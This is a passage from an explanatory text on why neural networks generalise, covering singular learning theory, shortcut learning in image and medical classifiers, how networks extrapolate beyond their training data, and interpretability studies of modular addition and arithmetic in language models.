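The formula also applies to separate regions of weights that fit the truth equally well. If their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1, the first region's advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. As Levine explains, this makes precise the claim that learning favours simple solutions, where "simple" means having a small learning coefficient, not fewer weights or a shorter description.

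SGD follows one path from its starting point rather than averaging over all settings, so it may never reach the region that Bayesian learning favours. For the loss $a^2b^2$, the Bayesian weighting slowly concentrates around the centre of the cross, where $a$ and $b$ are both zero, as the number of examples grows. Gradient descent with very small steps instead keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. If it starts at (0.8, 0.3), it ends near (0.74, 0), and more examples don't bring it closer to the centre.

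Random noise in the updates could in principle carry the weights from one region to another. Scherlis and Belrose note that a version of SGD with suitable added noise samples from the Bayesian distribution, but only after unrealistically long training. The noise in ordinary SGD is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper, which distorts the sampling. They therefore think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples exactly as Bayesian learning would, is probably false. They find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends in one low-loss region rather than another. Levine lists the link between Watanabe's theorem and gradient descent as an open problem, even for deep linear networks.

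### From simple to right

Suppose the two inputs of the single unit stand for the shape and colour of a digit, and they always agree in training, so the training examples are (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. Guess and check returns a unit that follows shape 36% of the time and one that follows colour 36% of the time. In the remaining cases, the output depends on both. The architecture favours functions of a single input, but "follow the shape" and "follow the colour" are equally simple by that measure and have equal volume, so the architecture does not favour the one that is right, which depends only on what the designers intended.

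Recording the colour as 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1 raises the share of units that follow colour to 76% and lowers the share that follow shape to 11%. The inputs still carry the same information, and each rule still uses the same number of them. The volume of a function therefore depends on how the designers encode the inputs as well as on the layout of the network. The encoding also affected the outcome of gradient descent in the corridor, where the size of one input determined whether the agent went to the coin.

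The image experiments in this dispute measured accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and Watanabe's theorem also assumes a single distribution. Alexander and colleagues used a harder test, with measurements unrelated to any in training, but they got a positive result only when the hidden table had the structure that the architecture was biased towards. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a solution generalises depends on the test examples as well as the training set. The same solution, with the same volume, can therefore generalise well to familiar inputs and badly to unfamiliar ones.

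Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection to explanations that appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Classical learning theory justifies a form of this principle, but for limited sets of functions rather than for simple individual ones. Its guarantees hold even if every function in the set is complicated. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but as a set they can fit arbitrary labels on any number of well-chosen points.

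The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual solution that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling this "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. The guess-and-check guarantee still depends on this assumption, because it is useful only if the right function is reasonably probable under random weights. Some guarantees for compressible networks likewise give useful numbers only when the solutions that fit the data are short in the chosen encoding.

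Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption. One is that the world itself is simple, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect, label and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. This seems a more modest explanation for success on held-out data, but it gives less reassurance about unfamiliar inputs. A pattern that is simple partly because of how people assembled the training set may not hold for inputs from elsewhere.

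## When the easy rule is the wrong one

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass. A network that detects grass can label most pictures of cows correctly, but it will miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this kind of rule a shortcut. It works on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution by relying on a correlation that does not hold elsewhere.

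In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape, so it had learned the position rule. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, though most people would call it the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have learned the position rule.

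"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction. The star-and-moon network did generalise to unfamiliar pictures, but with the wrong rule.

### Birds and their backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which the background was a shortcut of known strength. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

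A pre-trained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on these pictures, classified all of them correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each of the four combinations of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst combination was only 60.0%. The average doesn't show this because the smallest group makes up only 1.2% of the training set. The result was similar for photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 41.1%.

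A network can fit the exceptions to a shortcut without learning the intended rule well, probably by memorising many of them individually. After one pass through the bird pictures, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule using only the background would score. Further training raised the worst-group score to 100% on the training pictures but only 60% on new ones.

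Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This has little effect once a network fits every example, because no group has much loss left to reduce. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% for the birds and stayed at 41.1% for the celebrities. When a strong penalty on large weights prevented the networks from fitting every training example, the same method reached 84.6% for the birds and 86.7% for the celebrities.

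Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that making a network larger can lower its average error but raise its error on rare groups (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). They analysed a linear model and traced this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. In the bird data, a network that follows the background has to memorise only the roughly 240 pictures in which the bird and background don't match. Discarding some of the common training examples reduced the errors on rare groups.

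### Signs of the hospital

A shortcut can also arise when developers combine data from several sources. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of the systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai, and kept all the images from the third, Indiana, as an outside test.

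The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model got part of its higher score by recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

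A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves. Among patients from a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC in Indiana was therefore about what one would expect for one hospital, and the combined AUC of 0.931 was misleading.

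Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the groups differed in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
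| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on images from familiar hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each Indiana score is uncertain by roughly 0.1, and chance could explain some of the decline. The improvement on familiar hospitals was statistically clear.

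The training loss did not penalize using the hospital's signs, because they did predict pneumonia in the combined data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off implying that relying on such a correlation can improve performance on the training distribution. Retraining with new seeds would therefore probably not remove the problem, as with the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs.

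### One simple feature among many

Other shortcuts add no information, because the intended feature predicts the label just as well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied these by constructing data in which each feature's simplicity can be measured exactly. Their measure is the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. Their simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

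One dataset had a single one-cut feature and 49 four-cut features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained several types of network on it, then shuffled some of the features among the test examples so that those features no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect on their predictions. Even with 249 complex features, a wide network used only the simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to learn them.

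In one image experiment, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles alone.

Combining all the features would have given a much wider margin between the classes, so these nonlinear networks did not behave as the maximum-margin theorem predicts for linear ones. Gradient starvation may be part of the reason.

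The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In another dataset, a one-cut feature could predict 95% of the labels and several six-cut features could each predict all of them. The networks fitted between 98% and 100% of the training examples but scored only about 95% on new examples from the same distribution, because simplicity bias led them to rely on the one-cut feature.

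A medical example looks similar. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in prostate tissue. One type used infrared images, whose ten channels reflect the tissue's chemistry, and the other used ordinary stained slides of the same tissue. On new patients, average accuracy was 76.4% with infrared and 83.9% with stained slides. The infrared images did contain the necessary information, because a separate network could convert them into imitation stained slides, and a classifier trained on those scored 83.2%.

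Oh and colleagues then removed all spatial detail by averaging each image into a single set of channel values, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points for stained slides but by less than half a point for infrared images. The infrared classifier had apparently learned little of use beyond the average chemistry of the tissue, which is a fairly good predictor by itself. Oh and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between simplicity bias and the structure of infrared data.

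### What a rule costs

If a complex rule is more accurate, training might still prefer it once there are enough examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use data compression to predict when this happens. As when Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels with trained networks, the cost in bits covers both the rule itself and the information needed to correct its predictions. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected cost is

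$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

plus an amount that is the same for every rule. $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description. $D(p)$ is its excess error cost, the average number of extra bits per label compared with using the true probabilities. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves like the rule with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.25 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 2,100 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05 bits per example. If the inputs fully determine the labels, these losses correspond to accuracies of about 96% for the shortcut and 99.4% for the intended rule.

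| Training examples | Total cost of the shortcut | Total cost of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 bits | 2,150 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,600 bits | 2,600 bits |
| 100,000 | 25,100 bits | 7,100 bits |

The shortcut is cheaper below 10,000 examples and the intended rule is cheaper above. In general, the costs are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

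which here is 2,000 / 0.2. If the designers add examples that break the correlation, the shortcut's excess cost rises. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.45 bits would halve the switching point to 5,000 examples. But if the shortcut is as accurate as the intended rule on the training distribution, as "go right" is when the coin never moves, the denominator is zero and more examples of the same kind never produce a switch.

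To estimate $L(p)$ for a single feature, Marty and colleagues made the other features useless and trained networks on larger and larger samples. They added up the extra loss on new examples until the networks had learned the feature fully. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. The measure therefore depends on the network and does not explain why some features are easier to learn than others, but it gives a testable prediction of which feature a network will use when several are available.

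One experiment tested the prediction by training small networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as below five or at least five. Shape always gave the right answer, while colour (red or green) gave it 75% of the time, so encoding the labels using colour took about 0.81 more bits per example than using shape. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

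Marty and colleagues then varied how reliable and how complex the features were, and compared the predicted switching points with those of trained networks. The predicted and observed values were close, and their correlation was 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. The experiments also used easily separated features, which are rare in photographs or text, and networks with only two hidden layers.

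### When more data makes matters worse

In the digit experiment, more data led the networks to the intended rule because that rule was more accurate. Marty and colleagues also built a version in which the intended rule was less accurate than a complicated alternative. They flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two sources with opposite relationships between colour and label, so colour was useless by itself.

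Each image also had a pattern of dots along its right edge, taken from a list of 50 patterns for its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source and then use the colour to predict every label correctly, including the flipped ones. This rule takes much longer to describe than the shape rule, but it saves about 0.61 bits per example.

The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data. With more images, they switched to the patterns, and longer lists of patterns delayed the switch. The pattern rule lowers the loss on familiar sources but can fail on a new source with different patterns. More training data can therefore improve held-out accuracy while making out-of-distribution behaviour worse.

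Simplicity bias helps in this case because it keeps the network on the intended rule for longer. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes be useful. However, a developer would have to know how much data to use, and there may be no suitable amount. If a simple shortcut and a complicated, unreliable rule are both available, the network could switch from the shortcut to the complicated rule as the data grows, without ever preferring the intended one.

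### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of the bird dataset with different shares of matched backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the background replaced by plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in each test.

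| Matched backgrounds in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background in training did very badly on ordinary pictures from the worst group. With the misleading backgrounds removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%.

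The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained only this layer, using a small set of examples in which the shortcut did not predict the label. They report that this matched or outperformed the leading methods on standard tests for such shortcuts, with much less computation. The earlier two-feature network shows why this can work. Its weights, (0.1, 0.3), are larger for the large feature, but adding the input (1, −3) with target 1 to its training data would change them to (1, 0), so the network would use only the small feature.

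The birds are a favourable case, because the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and may already have had features for recognising them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top digit always predicted the label, the networks got every example wrong in the worst group of mismatched images. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still identify the lower image accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the top digit predicted the label in only 99% of training examples, the classifier could identify the vehicles too.

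These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who measured whether a feature affects the network's output, because a feature can be present in the earlier layers without affecting the output. But retraining the last layer requires examples that break the shortcut, so developers must either know what the shortcut is or have data varied enough to include exceptions to it.

### Texture, shape and invisible patterns

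It is harder to tell which feature a network relies on with ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that standard image networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. Their example is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which such networks label an elephant.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to tests that force a choice between conflicting cues, because a network might follow texture when it conflicts with shape but still lose more accuracy when shape is missing than when texture is. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the effect on networks and on people. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. Networks relied most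 on shape for ordinary photographs, colour for medical images, and texture for satellite and aerial images.

Local shape, such as the curve of an ear, is different from the outline of a whole animal. The newer result therefore contradicts the claim about texture more than the claim that networks neglect overall shape. It also means that a shortcut found in one field, or with one kind of test, may not apply to image networks in general.

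Some useful features are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often too small to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the change alters patterns that help to predict the label. These patterns lower the loss on both training and held-out images, so minimising the loss does not discourage a network from using them. They are unintended because people do not use them to recognise objects, and "non-robust" because a tiny change can make them indicate the wrong class. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider adversarial examples at least partly a result of shortcut learning. The stacked images of Shah and colleagues provide a visible parallel. When they computed one small change that would fool a network on many images, 99.3% of it fell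 on the digit rather than the vehicle.

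## What the learned program computes beyond its examples

A network that detects cows by the grass around them still gives an answer for a cow on a beach. Training selects a function that has an output for every input, including inputs far from any example. For some networks, we can use theory and experiments to predict roughly what the outputs for such inputs will be.

### Straight lines

The output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces joined at folds, where hidden units switch on or off. Training puts folds where bending the output helps fit the examples, and a fold far from the data would not improve the fit. Beyond the last fold, no unit switches on or off, so the output continues in a straight line.

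Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, illustrate this with networks trained to compute $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. The slope of the curve at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network outputs roughly $6x - 9$ beyond that point.

| $x$ | Correct output, $x^2$ | Straight-line output, $6x - 9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 591 |

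More examples from the same range would hardly improve the network's predictions outside it. When Rocha and colleagues increased the training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the network placed its folds better. But the extra points contain no information about how the curve bends beyond 3.

Every ReLU network has a finite number of folds, so it eventually becomes linear, but the last fold could lie far from the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how soon this happens. They proved that for very wide two-layer networks trained on the squared error, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a fixed value, with the difference shrinking at least as fast as one over the distance. Experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates gave similar results. Straight lines fitted to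 the networks' outputs just outside the training range accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

Extrapolating in a straight line is correct only for some tasks. The networks Xu and colleagues trained extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable training settings, they also extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

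A network needs examples in enough directions to learn even a linear function. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and the correct output is $x$. If every training input is positive, training never changes the second unit's weights, as with the inactive units in the corridor network. Its outgoing weight keeps its random initial value, which determines the output for every negative input. A plain linear model would have needed only one example. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer network can learn a linear function of $d$ inputs from $2d$ well-chosen examples, which lie in $d$ perpendicular directions and their opposites. They also proved that a large enough random sample works if the training distribution covers every direction. In their experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when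 one input was constant in the training data or some inputs always had the same sign.

They connect this condition to shortcuts, since a training set with camels only in deserts lacks some combinations of animal and background.

Rocha and colleagues distinguish two requirements for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the correct function exactly, and the training data must determine which of the network's possible functions is correct. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ meets both if its training range includes the corner at zero, and it then extrapolates almost perfectly. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight pieces, but a network trained on only three of the teeth has no data on where the other corners are.

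Most transformers use smoother hidden units than ReLU. A common type is GELU, which flattens out on one side and becomes a straight line on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that the output of a GELU network trained on $x^2$ grew without limit in both directions, because the network contained units facing each way. At $x = 200$ it output about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. With sigmoid units, which flatten on both sides, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

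Designers can sometimes build the necessary non-linear steps into the architecture if they know them in advance. For example, the shortest distance from a starting town to a destination can be found by taking each neighbour of the destination, adding the shortest distance from the start to that neighbour and the length of the connecting road, and choosing the smallest sum. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained parts only have to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues tested this idea on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network of points. With a suitable architecture and suitable training data, the networks predicted shortest distances well on graphs with sizes and road lengths absent from training.

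### One constant answer

Image classifiers often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs often drift towards a single constant. That constant is close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input,

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

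where $y_i$ is the correct output for training example $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. For the squared error, $c^*$ is the average of the correct outputs. For a classifier trained on the logarithmic loss, it is the frequency of each class. A digit reader trained on equal numbers of all ten digits would drift towards a probability of 10% for each.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight image and text datasets, with three kinds of loss. They measured how unfamiliar a set of test inputs was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the tested networks' outputs tended to be to the constant.

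This happens because in a trained network, the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along directions to which the next layer's weights respond. The features of unfamiliar inputs match these directions less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues observed this weakening in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They also calculated that the networks' output would be close to $c^*$ if the signal in a late layer vanished.

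A classifier's outputs would also become more uniform if all its scores shrank towards zero. To rule this out as the whole explanation, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a number and the uncertainty around it. The networks predicted greater uncertainty for less familiar inputs, as the drift towards $c^*$ would imply.

The constant depends on the loss, so it can be a cautious answer. In one experiment, networks learned to predict rewards of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one would earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain.

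Rocha and colleagues consider both patterns real and attribute them to differences between the networks. Straight-line growth occurs in networks whose output has no limit and which have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside a network. They observed this growth in networks that take a single number as input. The drift towards a constant occurs with high-dimensional inputs such as images, especially when normalisation limits the signal and the outputs are probabilities.

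Probabilities cannot grow without limit, but they can still become overconfident. Suppose a ReLU network without biases gives two classes scores of 2 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying every input number by ten multiplies the scores by ten, which raises that probability to almost 100%. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. The drift therefore depends on the signal weakening. Heavy noise may weaken it, but a change of scale may not. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial examples, and don't claim to know exactly when it occurs.

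A network that follows either pattern is not computing the intended function. Rocha and colleagues think the constant may be the more dangerous pattern in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than a number that is obviously too large.

### The rule of lowest degree

When each input variable can take only a few values, an unfamiliar input is a new combination of those values rather than a point far from the training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied this case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023). For example, the correct output might be the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can each be 1 or −1. If $x_2$ is always 1 in training, any input with $x_2 = -1$ is unfamiliar.

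| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Occurs in training | Correct output, $x_1x_2$ | Output of the rule $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

The rule "output $x_1$" has zero training loss but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is −1. The mixture $c\,x_1 + (1-c)\,x_1x_2$ also has zero training loss for every value of $c$.

Any function of inputs that are 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so $x_1$ has degree 1 and $x_1x_2$ has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network tend towards the minimum-degree solution, which fits the examples with as little weight as possible on high-degree products. Here that solution is $x_1$. Simplicity in this case means low degree, rather than a short description or a large volume of weight space.

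A random-feature model shows where the preference comes from. Its hidden weights keep their random starting values and training changes only the output layer, so gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights. With $d$ inputs, this sum is roughly $d$ times as large for a product of two inputs as for a single input. Training then effectively minimises $c_1^2 + d\,c_2^2$ subject to $c_1 + c_2 = 1$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the amounts of $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$. The minimum has $c_1 = d\,c_2$. If $d$ is 100, the network computes about $0.99x_1 + 0.01x_1x_2$, so when $x_2$ is −1 it outputs about $0.98x_1$ instead of $-x_1$.

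Abbe and colleagues proved that random-feature models have this preference in the limit of very many features and inputs. They also proved a version for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by a product of several weights and add a constant. These networks compute only linear functions, so the relevant choice is between an input that never changes and the constant.

Suppose the correct output is $x_2$, which is again always 1 in training, and the network computes $b + uvx_2$. The constant $b$ starts at zero, and $u$ and $v$ both start at $s$. With very small steps, training ends when

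$$b + s^2e^{2b} = 1$$

Larger starting weights weaken the preference for the lower degree. If $s$ is 0.01, the constant supplies more than 99.9% of the output, and the network still outputs about 1 when $x_2$ changes to −1. If $s$ is 0.5, the constant supplies 42%, and the network outputs −0.16 on that input. Both outputs are wrong, since the correct answer is −1.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues also found "leaky" solutions, which keep some weight on higher-degree products, in networks trained with larger learning rates or scaled so that their hidden weights move far from their starting values.

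### A procedure read from the weights

Researchers can sometimes work out the whole procedure a network uses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network trained on about 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them while still failing on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

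The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi ka/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Its middle layers combine these values using trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

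$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

The cosine is largest when $c$ is the right remainder. For 60 + 70, the answer 17 gives $a + b - c = 113$, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. But with a frequency of 1, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer next to it scores about −2.

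Finding sines and cosines in the weights does not prove that the network uses them. The networks Kirichenko and colleagues studied contained features that barely affected their output. Researchers can test for use with an intervention, in which they change or remove part of the computation and observe the output. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance collapsed. When they removed the other frequencies, it performed as well as before or better. The second test was a control, since removing almost anything might have damaged the network.

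Interventions have limits too. Removing a component can put the network in an internal state that never occurs in normal use, and that state, rather than the loss of the component's function, may cause the errors that follow. Another component may also take over the missing function, which hides the removed component's importance. The result covers only the inputs the researchers tested.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn a different method. These networks also place numbers on a circle, but they take the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles. The direction of the midpoint depends on $a + b$, while its distance from the centre is

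$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{113}\right)\right|$$

When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and gives little information about the sum. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 56, for example, the midpoint is 0.014 from the centre at frequency 1. At frequency 2, the same two numbers lie at almost the same point and the distance is close to 1, so one frequency can give information about the sum where another gives little.

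Both methods can get every pair right, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by measuring how the network's confidence varied with $a - b$ and how its output responded to changes in the input vectors. Modest changes to the network's width or its attention layer, which controls how the two inputs combine, could determine which method it learned. Some networks used several procedures at once.

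Nanda and colleagues drew their held-out pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, and the network's method works only for the 113 symbols in its vocabulary. If someone added a symbol for another number, its starting vector would be random, so the trigonometric calculation would have no useful input.

Rocha and colleagues describe the same limit in models of family relationships. Such a model may assign a fitted vector to each person and learn an approximate step from parent to child. It can then identify grandparents among people in the training data, but it has no fitted vectors for a new family, whereas the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent holds for anyone. Some networks, however, can apply a rule to new items. Rocha and colleagues cite a design by Webb and colleagues that separates abstract variables from descriptions of individual items and generalised almost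 perfectly to new items on a narrow range of tasks.

### Whole programs or collections of rules

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, and that modular addition is one example of this. A "program" here is a solution built from small pieces that each use only a few inputs. Another of his examples is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a unit that responds to dogs' heads takes its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

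The theoretical model for this idea is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it serves as a standard of comparison. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers often use it to explain deep learning, but also identifies a fundamental conflict between two computability requirements for such universal predictors.

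Furman presents the idea as a hypothesis and admits that complete explanations like the one for modular addition are rare. The hypothesis also lacks a precise definition of a program in a space of continuous weights. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) gives a precise treatment using singular learning theory, but for a smoothed version of a Turing machine, not for ordinary neural networks.

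One reader objected in the published comments that a network is already a program and that every setting of its weights has the same length, so the real claim must be that training finds simple functions. Furman replied that the procedure a network uses matters as well as the function it computes, because two networks that compute the same function can change differently under further training.

The same commenter argued that if a universal preference for simplicity were enough to explain accuracy on new examples, the choice of architecture and the use of altered copies of training images should affect that accuracy less than they do.

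Another objection was that gradient descent can miss short programs. A commenter described a task where the network had to determine whether an odd number of $k$ simple image questions had the answer "yes". Training on the final answer alone stopped working at about $k = 4$, but training on the answers to the individual questions as well worked up to about $k = 20$. Furman agreed that gradient descent differs from Solomonoff induction here and added the example of pseudorandom functions, which have short programs but look random to any fast test. If gradient descent could learn them efficiently, it could break standard cryptography.

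Evidence that some networks rely on many partial rules also challenges the hypothesis. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how several language models answer short arithmetic problems. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another those ending in 8. Other rules would then have to distinguish between 158, 168 and 178.

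Interventions supported this account. Switching off neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy on that problem more than switching off other important neurons did. But the models had to answer immediately, so the result does not show how they behave when they can write out their working or use a calculator.

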